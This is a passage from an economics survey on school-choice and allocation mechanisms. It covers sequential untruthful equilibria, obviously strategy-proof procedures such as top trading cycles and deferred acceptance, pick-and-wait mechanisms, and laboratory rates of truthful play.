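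Now suppose there are two such sets of items, and values add across them. Alice names a division of each, and Bob chooses a half of each. Bob might plan to leave Alice the worse half of both sets if she names her true divisions, giving her a total of 1 + 1 = 2. If she lies about the second set, he would leave her the better half of the first, giving her a total of 4 + 0 = 4. Lying is then better for her, so honesty is only an ex-post equilibrium. Asking about the sets one after the other doesn't help, because Bob can make his choice in the second set depend on what Alice said about the first.

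Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every short procedure has this problem. It must get Alice to reveal a lot about her divisions while Bob still has many possible answers, and at some point he can use what he has learned to punish her. The ex-post procedure needs a number of bits proportional to m, while any dominant-strategy procedure needs roughly 2ᵐ bits. With 20 items in each set, Alice and Bob can finish with 36 bits, but Bob's full report to the direct mechanism takes 184,756 bits.

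Requiring truthful play to be a dominant strategy, rather than only an ex-post equilibrium, increases the necessary communication at most exponentially. Any procedure can be replaced by a simultaneous one with at most that increase, and the two requirements coincide in a simultaneous procedure.

The example depends on preferences over bundles, which can take an enormous amount of information to describe. When each agent receives one object, the direct mechanism only needs each agent's ranking of the objects, and reporting it truthfully is always a dominant strategy. A complete ranking of 1,000 university programmes fits into about 8,530 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A computer can send that easily, though an applicant may find the ranking hard to compile.

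## Theory: untruthful equilibria when preferences are private

In a perfect ex-post equilibrium of straightforward play, honesty is optimal for each agent as long as the others are honest. But agents may not expect honesty from one another, and other expectations can support other equilibria. Schummer and Velez study this possibility when agents submit full reports in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Some places collect preferences similarly. In Wake County, North Carolina, parents can see totals of the preferences submitted so far, and some Estonian municipalities list each family's kindergarten choices on a public website.

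In Schummer and Velez's model, agents don't know each other's preferences but share a prior, which assigns a probability to each preference profile. They play a sequential equilibrium, meaning that every report is optimal given what the agent believes when she makes it. Her beliefs follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule where it applies. It doesn't apply after a report that has zero probability under the strategies, so her beliefs must then be the limit of those that would arise if agents made mistakes with a probability that shrinks to zero.

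### A bidder who will lose anyway

The simplest case is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With sealed bids, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Now suppose bidder 1 bids publicly before bidder 2. Bidder 2 bids her true value unless bidder 1 has already bid more than that, in which case she bids zero. Bidding zero is optimal in that case because she could win only by paying more than the object is worth to her.

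Say the object is worth 6 to bidder 1, and either 4 or 8 to bidder 2.

| Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 2's value | Bidder 2 bids | Result | Bidder 1 gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4 | 0 | 1 wins and pays 0 | 6 |
| 6 (honest) | 8 | 8 | 2 wins and pays 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 wins and pays 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 wins and pays 0 | 6 |

Bidder 1 does better by bidding 10. The seller then earns nothing, and the object sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. If bidder 2 always bid honestly, bidding 10 would be risky for bidder 1, because she might have to pay 8 for an object she values at 6.

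Wang and Zheng use a similar auction to show that honesty stops being a dominant strategy, but their second bidder's reaction may hurt her. Here bidder 2 loses nothing by reacting, so her reaction can be part of an equilibrium. This happens because the auction is bossy, meaning that a losing bidder can change what the winner pays without changing her own result.

DA is also bossy, and the same thing can happen under it. In the three-agent example, agent 1 ranks the objects b, a, c, and agents 2 and 3 rank them a, b, c. The priorities are 1, 3, 2 at a; 2, 1, 3 at b; and 3, 1, 2 at c. As shown earlier, if agents 1 and 2 are honest, agent 3 gets c whether she is honest or ranks c first, but ranking c first lets the other two have their favourites.

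Suppose that all three agents know these rankings and report in the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 3 plans to put c first if agent 1 leaves c off her list and agent 2 is honest, and to report honestly otherwise. Agent 1 then gets a if she submits her true ranking and b if she lists only b and a. Agent 3 loses nothing by following this plan, agent 2 gets her favourite, and nobody can gain by deviating. Agent 1 therefore has a strict incentive to misreport, even though all three agents know each other's preferences.

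### A truthful report that misleads

Non-bossiness does not always rule out untruthful equilibria. Under a non-bossy rule, a lie that makes no difference to the agent who tells it makes no difference to anyone else, so earlier agents have no reason to provoke it. Schummer and Velez show that this reasoning fails when agents can be wrong about how much a lie will harm them.

In their example, four agents divide four units of a divisible good under the uniform rule. Each agent has an ideal amount, called her peak, and her payoff is minus the distance between her peak and what she gets. If the reported peaks add up to more than four, each agent gets the smaller of her reported peak and a common share. If they add up to less, she gets the larger of the two. The common share is set so that the agents' amounts total four. This rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy.

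Three combinations of peaks for agents 1, 3 and 4 are equally likely:

| Agent 1's peak | Agent 3's peak | Agent 4's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 2's peak is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the others. The agents announce their peaks publicly in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. In the equilibrium, everyone is honest with two exceptions:

- Agent 1 reports 2.5 when her peak is 3.
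- Agent 2 reports 2 whenever agent 1 reports 3, even if her own peak is 1.

Agent 1 is never supposed to report 3. If she does, agent 2 believes that agent 1's peak is 2, and hence that agents 3 and 4 also have peaks of 2 and will say so. The reports would then add up to far more than four, and agent 2 would get one unit whether she reported 1 or 2, so she thinks she loses nothing by exaggerating.

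When agent 1's peak really is 3, agents 3 and 4 want nothing, and the exaggeration matters a great deal:

| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2's peak | Agent 2 reports | Agents 1, 2, 3, 4 get | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 1 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 3 (honest) | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −1 |

Agent 1's expected payoff is −1 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies, so she strictly prefers to lie. When agent 2's peak is 1, all four agents would get exactly what they want if everyone were honest. In the equilibrium, agent 1 instead gets too little, and agents 3 and 4 each get a quarter of a unit that they don't want.

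Non-bossiness does not prevent this untruthful equilibrium, because agent 2's exaggeration is harmless to her only in the situation she imagines. In the actual situation, if her peak were 1, she would receive 2 units and regret her report. Agent 1 foresees this mistake and avoids it by not telling the truth.

Agent 2 takes a report of 3 as proof that agent 1's peak is 2. This belief is not absurd, because an agent 1 with a peak of 2 gets one unit whether she reports 2 or 3, while one with a peak of 2.5 or 3 would lose by reporting 3, given how agent 2 responds. In their online appendix, Schummer and Velez show that the equilibrium passes two standard tests that reject equilibria that rest on unreasonable beliefs, one by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps and a more general one by Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson.

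### The same effect with indivisible objects

A strict incentive to lie can also arise under serial dictatorship. In one example, three agents choose among three objects in the priority order 3, 2, 1, but report publicly in the opposite order, 1, 2, 3. Everyone knows that agent 2 ranks the objects a, b, c. Two preference profiles are equally likely. In the first, agent 3 wants c and agent 1 ranks the objects b, a, c. In the second, agent 3 wants a and agent 1 ranks them a, b, c.

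In one equilibrium, agent 1 always reports a, b, c. Agent 2 learns nothing from this and puts a first, because agent 3 may leave it for her. If agent 1 reports b, a, c instead, agent 2 is surprised and concludes that agent 3 wants a. She then believes she cannot get a, so she may as well put b first.

| When agent 3 wants c, agent 1 reports | Agent 2 puts first | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (honest) | b | 1-a, 2-b, 3-c |
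| a, b, c | a | 1-b, 2-a, 3-c |

Agent 1 prefers b, so she strictly prefers to lie. When agent 3 wants a, agent 1 gets c whatever she reports, so that type again loses nothing by making an unexpected report. The example is milder than the one with the uniform rule because, although agent 1 has no reason to tell the truth in this equilibrium, her lie leads to the same allocation as if everyone were honest.

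### When every equilibrium gives the honest result

Both examples depend on a prior under which one agent's preferences rule out some preferences for another. Schummer and Velez's main condition excludes this. A prior μ has *Cartesian support* if, for all profiles P and P′ and every agent i,

μ(P) > 0 and μ(P′) > 0 imply μ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ) > 0.

In words, if we take a possible profile and replace one agent's preferences with others that she might have, the result must also be possible, though it may be very unlikely. Independent preferences satisfy the condition, and so does any prior that gives every profile some probability. Known preferences satisfy it trivially, since there is only one possible profile. It fails if, for example, everyone knows that agents 1 and 3 have identical tastes but not what those tastes are.

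They prove in Theorem 1 that if a rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, the order of reports is fixed and known, and the prior has Cartesian support, then every sequential equilibrium gives all agents the same payoffs as honesty would. Agents may still lie in equilibrium, but this doesn't change anyone's welfare. Under the same conditions, honesty is always a best response (Theorem 2), so no agent has a strict incentive to lie.

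The proof works backwards from the last agent, who knows all the other reports. Any report she makes in equilibrium therefore gives her the same payoff as the truth. By non-bossiness, it also gives the others the same payoffs, so earlier agents can treat her as honest.

Under strategy-proofness, an agent in the middle of the order can never do better by lying than by telling the truth if the agents after her are honest. If she lies in equilibrium, the lie must therefore do exactly as well as the truth for every combination of later preferences she considers possible. Cartesian support guarantees that the actual combination is one of these, whatever earlier agents have reported. Her lie therefore leaves her no worse off, and non-bossiness ensures that it doesn't harm the others. In the examples, by contrast, agent 2 had ruled out the preferences that the later agents actually had.

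With two agents, equilibrium play under any strategy-proof and non-bossy rule gives the same payoffs as honest play, even without Cartesian support. This is because the first agent has seen no reports that could mislead her, and the second has no later reports to predict. The serial dictatorship example therefore uses the smallest possible number of agents, three.

A random order requires stronger conditions if agents see earlier reports without names. Schummer and Velez's second example again uses the uniform rule, now with eight units and independent preferences. Agents 1, 2 and 3 always want at least 2.5 units and usually exactly 2.5. Agent 4 usually wants none. In equilibrium, the first agent to report never reports 3. If the first report were 3, agents 1, 2 and 3 would conclude that it came from agent 4, expect high demand from everyone else, and exaggerate because they think doing so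 would not make them worse off.

Suppose agent 1 reports first and wants 3 units. If she is honest, she most likely gets 8/3, 11/4 or 3 units, each with equal probability, for an average of about 2.81. If she reports 2.9, she almost always gets 2.9.

To rule this out, Schummer and Velez require that all agents have the same set of possible preferences, in addition to Cartesian support. The rule must also be weakly anonymous, meaning that an agent's welfare doesn't change when the others swap reports among themselves. Serial dictatorship is not weakly anonymous, since an agent's welfare can depend on whether the person who wants her favourite object chooses before or after her. TTC isn't either, because it coincides with serial dictatorship when all objects have the same priorities.

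| Rule | Fixed and known order, Cartesian support | Random order, reports without names |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Covered | Not covered |
| TTC | Covered | Not covered |
| DA | Not covered, because it is bossy | Not covered |

DA's row does not apply when all schools have the same priorities, because DA then coincides with serial dictatorship. The theorem also applies to the first two rules if an organiser who wants a random order draws and announces it in advance.

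The protection that Cartesian support gives can be very weak. Suppose we add the two missing profiles to the serial dictatorship example, each with a probability of one in a million. The bad equilibrium disappears because agent 2 can no longer be certain that agent 3 wants a, so she might get a by putting it first. But her reason to be truthful may now be a tiny chance of getting a instead of b, which an actual applicant may ignore even though a fully rational agent would act on it.

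### Why the positive theorems still hold

These results are consistent with those of Bó and Hakimov and of Mackenzie and Zhou, which show that an honest equilibrium exists. Schummer and Velez prove that one also exists when agents report their full preferences in turn. Under any strategy-proof rule, bossy or not, and for any prior and any order of agents, there is a sequential equilibrium in which everyone is always honest. In the serial dictatorship example, if agent 1 expects agent 2 to be honest after every report, she has no reason to hide her ranking. The example therefore has both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium, which differ in what agent 1 expects agent 2 to do after an unexpected report.

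Each of the dishonest equilibria above also requires an agent to lie without expecting to gain. Suppose that agents tell the truth whenever no lie would be strictly better. The last agent is then honest, because the rule is strategy-proof. The second-to-last agent knows this, so she can't gain by lying either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent. A slight preference for honesty would therefore remove all these equilibria, even for bossy rules.

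It is doubtful that people have that preference, at least in auctions. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2019) reanalyses a 2007 experiment on sealed-bid second-price auctions by James Andreoni and colleagues. Bids equalled true values 68% of the time when bidders knew only their own value, but 51% when they knew everybody's. In the second case, losing bidders often bid more than their own value, which Andreoni and colleagues attribute to spite, and revenue was 7.4% above the second-highest value. So people who had little at stake did use their freedom to affect others, but they raised the winner's price, whereas the equilibrium with zero bids requires them to lower it.

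Asking everyone to report at once doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium either. In Velez and Brown's example of TTC, two house owners each prefer the other's house. If both point to their own house, neither can gain by changing her report alone, and they miss a trade that both want. Reporting in turn solves this problem. Once the first owner has publicly pointed to the second's house, the second strictly gains by pointing back, and the first can anticipate this.

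Velez and Brown argue that the missed trade is implausible even with simultaneous reports. They consider only equilibria that are limits of behaviour in which agents more often choose the reports that serve them better. Each owner then points to the other's house at least some of the time, which gives the other a reason to do the same. They prove that all equilibria of this kind lead to the rule's outcome, for every common prior, exactly when the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. TTC has both properties, but DA does not. DA's equilibria of this kind still lead to its outcome if every agent considers every profile of the others' preferences possible, because a lie that is harmless against some profiles then hurts the liar against others. This result concerns direct mechanisms, so it doesn't rule out equilibria in which agents respond to earlier reports.

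### From full reports to picks

In Schummer and Velez's model, each agent reports once, and their theorems don't cover procedures in which an agent chooses several times. The same problem can arise when agents pick, as the serial dictatorship example shows. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 make their first picks publicly in that order, and that anyone who loses her pick then chooses again. The beliefs are the same as before, and agent 3 wants c.

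| | Agent 1 honestly starts with b | Agent 1 starts with a |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks | b, because she believes a is out of reach | a |
| Agent 3 picks | c | c |
| Agent 1 then picks | a | b |

Agent 1 gets her favourite only if she picks something else first. In the first column, agent 2 would have done better to pick a as well, but by the time agent 3 picks c, agent 2 holds b and gets no new menu.

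This requires agent 2 to see agent 1's pick before making hers. In Bó and Hakimov's PAO mechanisms, everyone picks in the first round, and agents see only their own menus. Under serial dictatorship, an agent's picks then don't affect the menus of those ahead of her, and those behind her can't affect what she gets. Honest picking is therefore dominant, so no belief about the others can give her a strict incentive to lie. The same is true of any procedure in which reaction-proofness makes honesty dominant. The usual form of serial dictatorship, where agents choose in priority order and keep what they choose, also avoids the problem, even though all picks are public.

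These equilibria are consistent with the uniqueness of perfect ex-post equilibrium, which holds for the canonical versions of serial dictatorship and DA. Uniqueness excludes only other strategies that remain optimal for every preference profile. Agent 2's response to the surprising pick is optimal only if agent 3 wants a. If she knew that agent 3 wanted c, she would pick a herself. Her strategy is therefore not part of any ex-post equilibrium, but it can still be optimal given her beliefs.

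Under DA, untruthful equilibria can arise in the canonical mechanism itself, even when preferences are known. In the three-agent example, suppose agents 1 and 2 pick their favourites, b and a, while agent 3 immediately picks c. Everyone keeps their pick, so the allocation is 1-b, 2-a, 3-c instead of the DA allocation 1-a, 2-b, 3-c. Agent 3 has no reason to start with a, because the resulting chain of rejections would leave her with c anyway. These picks are part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium but not of an ex-post equilibrium, since agent 3 could have kept a if agent 1 had wanted nothing.

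This example conflicts with the result, which Bó and Hakimov attribute to Kawase and Bando, that the subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome is unique. It would arise even if the agents picked publicly one at a time, since agent 3 could still go straight to c. The example is consistent with the weaker result that Mackenzie and Zhou attribute to the same work, that honesty is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

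## Theory: comparison with obviously strategy-proof procedures

Even if honesty is a dominant strategy, an agent may have to work through many cases before she can see that it is. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard that spares her this work. It compares honesty with each alternative strategy at the points where the two first call for different moves. Honesty is obviously dominant for agent i if, at every such point,

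(worst possible result of honesty) Rᵢ (best possible result of the alternative).

A procedure is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if honesty is obviously dominant for every agent and every ranking. Honesty is obviously dominant for agent i if, at any point where lying would first depart from it, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good for i as the best possible result of lying. "Possible" covers everything the others might do and every history that looks the same to i at that point. Obvious dominance is harder to satisfy than ordinary dominance, which holds the others' behaviour fixed and compares the two results case by case.

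### One rule, three procedures

An organiser can run serial dictatorship in at least three ways, and only one of them is obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Suppose the priority order is 1, 2, 3 and agent 2 ranks the objects a, b, c from best to worst.

| Procedure | Worst result of putting a first | Best result of putting b first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns, and a is still there | a | b |
| Agents submit rankings | b | a |
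| Agents pick in a PAO mechanism | b | a |

When agents take turns, agent 2 keeps whatever she takes, so she only has to compare the objects in front of her. In the other two procedures, she gets b after an honest start if agent 1 takes a, and she gets a after a dishonest start if agent 1 takes b. These results require different choices by agent 1, and for any given choice, honesty is at least as good. But agent 2 has to consider each of agent 1's choices separately to see this.

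Li gives two justifications for the standard. First, some agents know which results can follow from their own moves but can't work out how two of their strategies would fare against the same behaviour by others. Li proves that such agents can recognise a strategy as dominant exactly when it is obviously dominant. Second, a rule has an OSP procedure exactly when an organiser can carry it out by making each agent only promises whose breach that agent could detect. Under DA, by contrast, an agent who loses her pick has to take it on trust that somebody with higher priority wanted the object.

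### Why top trading cycles and deferred acceptance fail

Li shows that TTC has no OSP procedure when three agents each own a house. Each house has the same number as its owner. Suppose we know that every agent likes her own house least, but not which of the other two she prefers. If TTC had an OSP procedure for all rankings, that procedure would also work for these few.

Some agent must be the first to reveal her preference. Suppose it is agent 1, who prefers house 2.

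| Agent 1 says she wants | What the others want | Agent 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| House 2 (honest) | 2 wants house 3, and 3 wants house 2 | House 1 |
| House 3 | 3 wants house 1 | House 3 |

If agent 1 answers honestly, the worst she can get is her own house, and a lie could get her something better. By symmetry, neither of the other two agents can go first. Telling agent 1 in advance what the others want would help her, but then one of them would have to answer first, without that help.

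Li proves that no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by deviating from an OSP procedure. TTC also has that property and still fails, so coalitions are not the obstacle here.

Similarly, Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that stable rules do not, in general, have an obviously strategy-proof procedure, as Mandal and Roy (2020) report in *Obviously Strategy-proof Implementation of Assignment Rules*. A small example shows the difficulty for deferred acceptance. The priorities are 1, 2, 3 at a; 2, 3, 1 at b; and 3, 1, 2 at c. Each agent has one of two rankings.

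| Agent | One possible ranking | The other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | c, b, a |
| 2 | c, b, a | a, c, b |
| 3 | a, c, b | b, a, c |

Suppose agent 1 reveals her ranking first, and it is b, a, c. If agent 3 has the same ranking, agent 3 gets b because of higher priority, and agent 1 gets a. Now suppose agent 1 instead claims the ranking c, b, a, and the other two agents both have the ranking a, c, b. Agent 2 keeps a, agent 3 moves on to c and displaces agent 1, and agent 1 gets b. The best outcome of lying is therefore better for agent 1 than the worst outcome of honesty, which obvious strategy-proofness rules out. The agents' positions are symmetric, so no agent can go first in an obviously strategy-proof procedure.

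This covers only DA, but every other stable rule fails even ordinary strategy-proofness when agents can have any ranking. DA has an OSP procedure under special priorities. For instance, if all objects have the same priorities, DA coincides with serial dictatorship, and agents can choose one after another in priority order.

### When only two agents own everything

In both of these cases, three agents each have first claim to a different object. Peter Troyan's 2019 condition for TTC, weak acyclicity, rules this pattern out. It requires that, for any group of agents and any set of objects, no more than two agents in the group have the group's highest priority for one or more of the objects. The three-agent example from the earlier sections fails the condition because agent 1 has the highest priority for a, agent 2 for b and agent 3 for c.

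Mandal and Roy describe how TTC can run when two agents own everything. Suppose agent 1 owns a and c, and agent 2 owns b. The organiser asks each owner either to take one of her own objects and leave, or to wait. If agent 1 wants b, she can safely wait, because a and c remain hers until she leaves. If agent 2 also waits, she must want something that agent 1 owns, so each takes her favourite from the other's objects. If agent 2 takes b instead, somebody else may become an owner, and the procedure continues. This would not work with a third owner, because agent 2 might want the third owner's object instead of one of agent 1's.

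Troyan's condition is sufficient, but Mandal and Roy found that it is not necessary, contrary to his theorem. The exact requirement, which they call dual ownership, is that at most two agents own all the remaining objects at each stage TTC can reach. For example, suppose four agents compete for three objects, agent 1 has first priority for all of them, and agents 2, 3 and 4 each have second priority for a different one. If agent 1 left without an object, the other three agents would own one each. But if she finds every object acceptable, as Mandal and Roy assume, she always takes one, which leaves two objects and at most two owners. If she might want nothing, she could leave without one, and Li's argument would apply.

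Mandal and Roy's main theorem covers a wider class. In a hierarchical exchange rule, which Pápai introduced as a generalisation of TTC, agents trade what they own, and any other objects a departing agent owned pass to heirs. Who inherits an object may depend on what the departing agents received. Mandal and Roy prove that the efficient, non-bossy rules with an OSP procedure are exactly the hierarchical exchange rules with dual ownership.

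### Clinching and passing

Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, characterise all OSP procedures without money when agents may have any strict ranking of their possible results. Each such procedure is equivalent to what they call a millipede game. On her turn, an agent can *clinch* one of certain objects, which means taking it and leaving the game. She may also have one option to *pass* and stay in the game. If an object she has not yet been able to clinch becomes unattainable for her, she must then be able to clinch anything she could have clinched earlier.

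An honest agent passes until she is offered the best object she could still get, and then clinches it. Passing is safe because the condition on lost objects lets her go back to the best of her earlier offers if she can no longer get anything better.

Seeing that a strategy is obviously dominant may take a lot of foresight. In one of Pycia and Troyan's examples, two agents share 100 objects. The first agent ranks object 100 first and object 1 second, and her first move lets her take object 1 or pass. Passing is obviously dominant, but she may have to wait through dozens of moves before she can take object 100 or return to object 1. If the other agent clinches an object within his first 50 moves, she may choose only from her earlier offers, but if he does so later, she may choose from everything that remains. Pycia and Troyan compare this to chess, where, if White can force a win, the winning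 strategy is obviously dominant even though it is not obvious in the ordinary sense.

They therefore define stricter standards, based on how far ahead an agent has to plan. Under *one-step simplicity*, she needs to consider only her next move. A millipede game meets this standard if, whenever an agent passes, she can clinch on her next turn either everything she could have clinched before or everything that was possible but not yet on offer. The take-or-wait procedure meets it because an owner who waits can next choose from the other owner's objects or, failing that, from all of her own.

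*Strong obvious strategy-proofness* assumes that agents cannot plan their later moves, so an honest move must be at least as good as any other even if the agent then plays the rest of the game badly. The procedures that meet this standard essentially have agents take turns. Each agent moves at most once, and if at least three objects are possible for her, she takes one from a menu and keeps it. The order may depend on earlier choices, and the menu need not contain every remaining object. If only two objects are possible for her, she may instead be offered a choice between taking one of them and leaving the result to others.

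### Waiting to pick, and picking and waiting

An honest agent in a millipede game waits until she can take the best object she can still get. In a PAO mechanism, she picks that object immediately and waits to see if she keeps it. Bó and Hakimov point out that these strategies are close, since in both procedures an agent ends up with the last object she chose. The agent in the millipede game chooses only once, but she has to infer which objects she may be able to get later. A canonical PAO menu lists those objects, though an agent may lose her pick and have to choose again.

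Their Proposition 4 states that every non-bossy rule with an OSP procedure also has a PAO mechanism in which honest picking is weakly dominant. One way to see why is to let the organiser play the millipede game on the agents' behalf. All agents first pick from the objects they could ever get. Whenever the game reaches an agent's turn, the organiser looks at her current pick:

- If she can clinch it now, the organiser clinches it for her.
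- If she can't clinch it yet but might still get it, the organiser passes for her.
- If she can no longer get it, she picks again from everything she can still get, and the organiser acts on the new pick.

If an agent's pick is no longer possible when the game ends, she receives a menu with the one result left for her. Menus only shrink, and every agent receives her last pick, so this is a PAO mechanism. The organiser only needs to know an agent's favourite among the objects still possible, which an honest pick reveals, so if all agents pick honestly, the allocation is the same as in the millipede game.

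Honest picking is also dominant if picks are private. The menus that agents see then depend only on the moves in the millipede game, so any way of picking amounts to a strategy in that game, where the honest strategy is dominant. This argument would fail if picks were public, because a pick, unlike a pass, reveals which object an agent is waiting for. Others could then react to what it reveals, as in Mackenzie and Zhou's copying example.

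Non-bossiness matters because an agent who clinches an object may also send a message that affects only the others. Mandal and Roy give an example of a rule in which agent 1 receives her favourite of three objects, a, b and c. If she ranks b above c, agent 2 chooses next, and otherwise agent 3 does. An OSP procedure can ask agent 1 to take an object and say which of b and c she prefers. Her answer about b and c doesn't affect her, so she loses nothing by answering honestly.

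No PAO mechanism can run this rule, even though the rule is efficient and has an OSP procedure. Suppose agent 1 picks a, and agents 2 and 3 both have the ranking a, b, c. They lose a and both pick b. Which of them should keep b depends on how agent 1 ranks b and c, and the mechanism can learn this only by taking a away from her, which is the same informational gridlock as before.

| Rule | OSP procedure | PAO mechanism with honest equilibrium |
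|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | Yes |
| TTC, at most two owners at each stage | Yes | Yes |
| TTC, any priorities | Not in general | Yes |
| DA, any priorities | Not in general | Yes |
| Mandal and Roy's bossy rule | Yes | No |

The PAO format covers the rules that matter most for school admissions and excludes a rather contrived one, but it gives agents a weaker guarantee than obvious strategy-proofness. For serial dictatorship, where both formats are available, taking turns gives agents stronger incentives to play truthfully.

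### Who should learn what

Pycia and Troyan prove that if honesty is obviously dominant when some moves are hidden, it remains so when all moves are public. An agent who learns more can rule out some histories, which can only raise the worst result of honesty and lower the best result of a lie.

Ordinary dominance does not give this protection, because the information may let others react to an agent's honesty. Wang and Zheng note that this danger disappears when honesty is obviously dominant, because the agent then does at least as well by being honest even if the others respond to honesty in the way that is worst for her and to lying in the way that is best for her.

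Telling an agent what another has chosen makes her own choice simpler, but it may harm the other agent. Serial dictatorship works so well because each agent learns only about agents who have finished. An organiser can tell agent 2 what agent 1 has taken, because agent 2 can no longer affect what agent 1 gets. In TTC with three owners, someone always has to answer while the others can still affect what she gets.

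### Allowing a few cases

*Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle* (Chew and Wang, 2022) defines a series of conditions between dominance and obvious dominance. Under the sure-thing principle, if you would choose something knowing that an event will happen, and would also choose it knowing that it won't, you should choose it without knowing which. The paper lets an agent divide the possibilities into k cases. Honesty is k-obviously dominant if, within each case, its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. When k = 1, this is Li's definition of obvious dominance.

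In the ranked-list and PAO versions of serial dictatorship, agent 2 needs to consider only two cases. If agent 1 takes a, agent 2 gets b by being honest, which is the best she can do. Otherwise, she gets a by being honest. An agent in position p needs to consider at most p cases, one for each possible number of her top objects taken before the first one that remains. By this measure, honest picking is quite easy for agents near the front of the order and harder for those at the back.

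Chew and Wang also show that a small change in the rules can make a procedure fail the one-case standard. Li's leading example of an OSP procedure is an ascending auction, and in his experiment nobody won the prize if there was a tie. If a lottery among the tied bidders decides who wins instead, honesty is no longer obviously dominant. A bidder who drops out early might win a tie at a low price, while one who stays in might win nothing. The argument for honesty holds again if bidders consider two cases separately, a tie and no tie.

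### Trading in three stages

For TTC with more than two owners, Chew and Wang designed a procedure in 2026 that keeps as much as possible of the take-or-wait format. Wang and Zheng extend it to all hierarchical exchange rules. Only agents who currently own something have to answer, and each round has up to three stages:

1. *Renunciation.* Owners say in turn whether their favourite remaining object is among their own. The first who says yes takes it and leaves, which ends the round.
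2. *Designation.* If all of them say no, each in turn names the owner whose objects include her favourite. This stage stops as soon as the named partners form a cycle.
3. *Assertion.* Each agent in the cycle picks an object from her partner's and leaves with it.

The leftover objects then pass to their new owners. An agent whose partner is still there keeps that partner. If her partner has left but all the objects in the set she said contained her favourite are still there, she continues from that smaller set, so she never has to contradict or repeat an earlier answer. Agents see only their own options.

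In the three-agent example, agent 1 owns a and wants b, agent 2 owns b and wants a, and agent 3 owns c and wants a. All three renounce. Agent 1 names agent 2, agent 2 names agent 1, and they trade. Agent 3 then receives c without naming anyone. In the PAO version, she would have picked a and lost it.

Wang and Zheng prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in this procedure for every hierarchical exchange rule. As in Mackenzie and Zhou's version of TTC, an agent's only way to influence what others see is to trade and leave.

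Two of the three stages also pass Li's test when their questions are taken separately. An owner who truthfully renounces will end up with something at least as good as her best own object, which is the most a false claim could get her. In the assertion stage, she receives what she picks. Only the designation stage can fail, because an agent may name the owner of her favourite object and then see that owner trade with somebody else, as in Li's example with three houses. With two owners, there is only one possible partner, so the procedure needs no designation stage and is OSP.

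## Laboratory comparisons of picking and ranking

In theory, agents have the strongest reason to be honest in an OSP procedure, a weaker one in a strategy-proof direct mechanism, and often the weakest in a PAO mechanism. But laboratory subjects are often more honest when they pick than when they submit a full ranking, and they have a lot of trouble with some parts of OSP procedures.

In most of these experiments, students play the applicants. The experimenter attaches a payment to each object, so each student's true ranking is known, and then checks whether the student's choices match it.

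### Two rules in three versions

Bó and Hakimov tested PAO mechanisms on 296 students at the Technical University of Berlin. The subjects played in fixed groups of eight, with eight objects to allocate. A subject earned €22 for her favourite object and €3 less for each place further down her ranking, with €1 for the last. Each group played 21 rounds, each with new preferences and priorities, and a random draw at the end selected one round for payment. Preferences had a common component, so subjects tended to want the same objects. They knew only their own rankings.

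Each subject used one type of procedure throughout. In the Direct treatment, 96 subjects submitted full rankings. Another 96 picked from canonical PAO menus, and 104 used OSP procedures. The rules came in a fixed order:

| Rounds | Direct and PAO treatments | OSP treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | TTC, cyclic priorities | TTC, acyclic priorities |
| 8–14 | TTC, acyclic priorities | TTC, acyclic priorities |
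| 15–21 | Serial dictatorship | Serial dictatorship |

Acyclic priorities never leave more than two owners at once, so TTC has an OSP procedure. The OSP group therefore never faced cyclic ones.

A subject in the Direct treatment counted as truthful if she listed all eight objects in the right order. In the other treatments, she counted as truthful if every choice she actually made was honest.

| Rule | Direct | PAO | OSP |
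|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | – |
| TTC, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |

All the differences within a row are statistically significant except the one between 72% and 75%. The 35% for full rankings under TTC is low but not unusual. Bó and Hakimov cite earlier TTC experiments with rates between 30% and 85%. The highest rate comes from a study in which subjects had to rank only three schools.

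The comparison under cyclic priorities is the cleanest because both groups played it first, which is why Bó and Hakimov chose the fixed order. By the later rounds, the groups had different experience. The OSP group was the best prepared, having played 14 rounds of the same TTC procedure before serial dictatorship began, and Bó and Hakimov acknowledge that this may have favoured OSP. However, the OSP group was already more truthful in its first seven rounds than the other groups were later. Its 98% rate under serial dictatorship is also close to the rate in an experiment by Hakimov, Dorothea Kübler and Siqi Pan, whose subjects took turns without first playing another procedure. Practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the OSP results.

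The 77% rate of truthful play under TTC combines two kinds of decision with very different rates. Subjects played truthfully in 93% of the 836 cases where they already had first claim to their favourite remaining object and only had to take it (clinching). They did so in only 56% of the 620 cases where they had to turn down their own objects and wait for a better one (passing).

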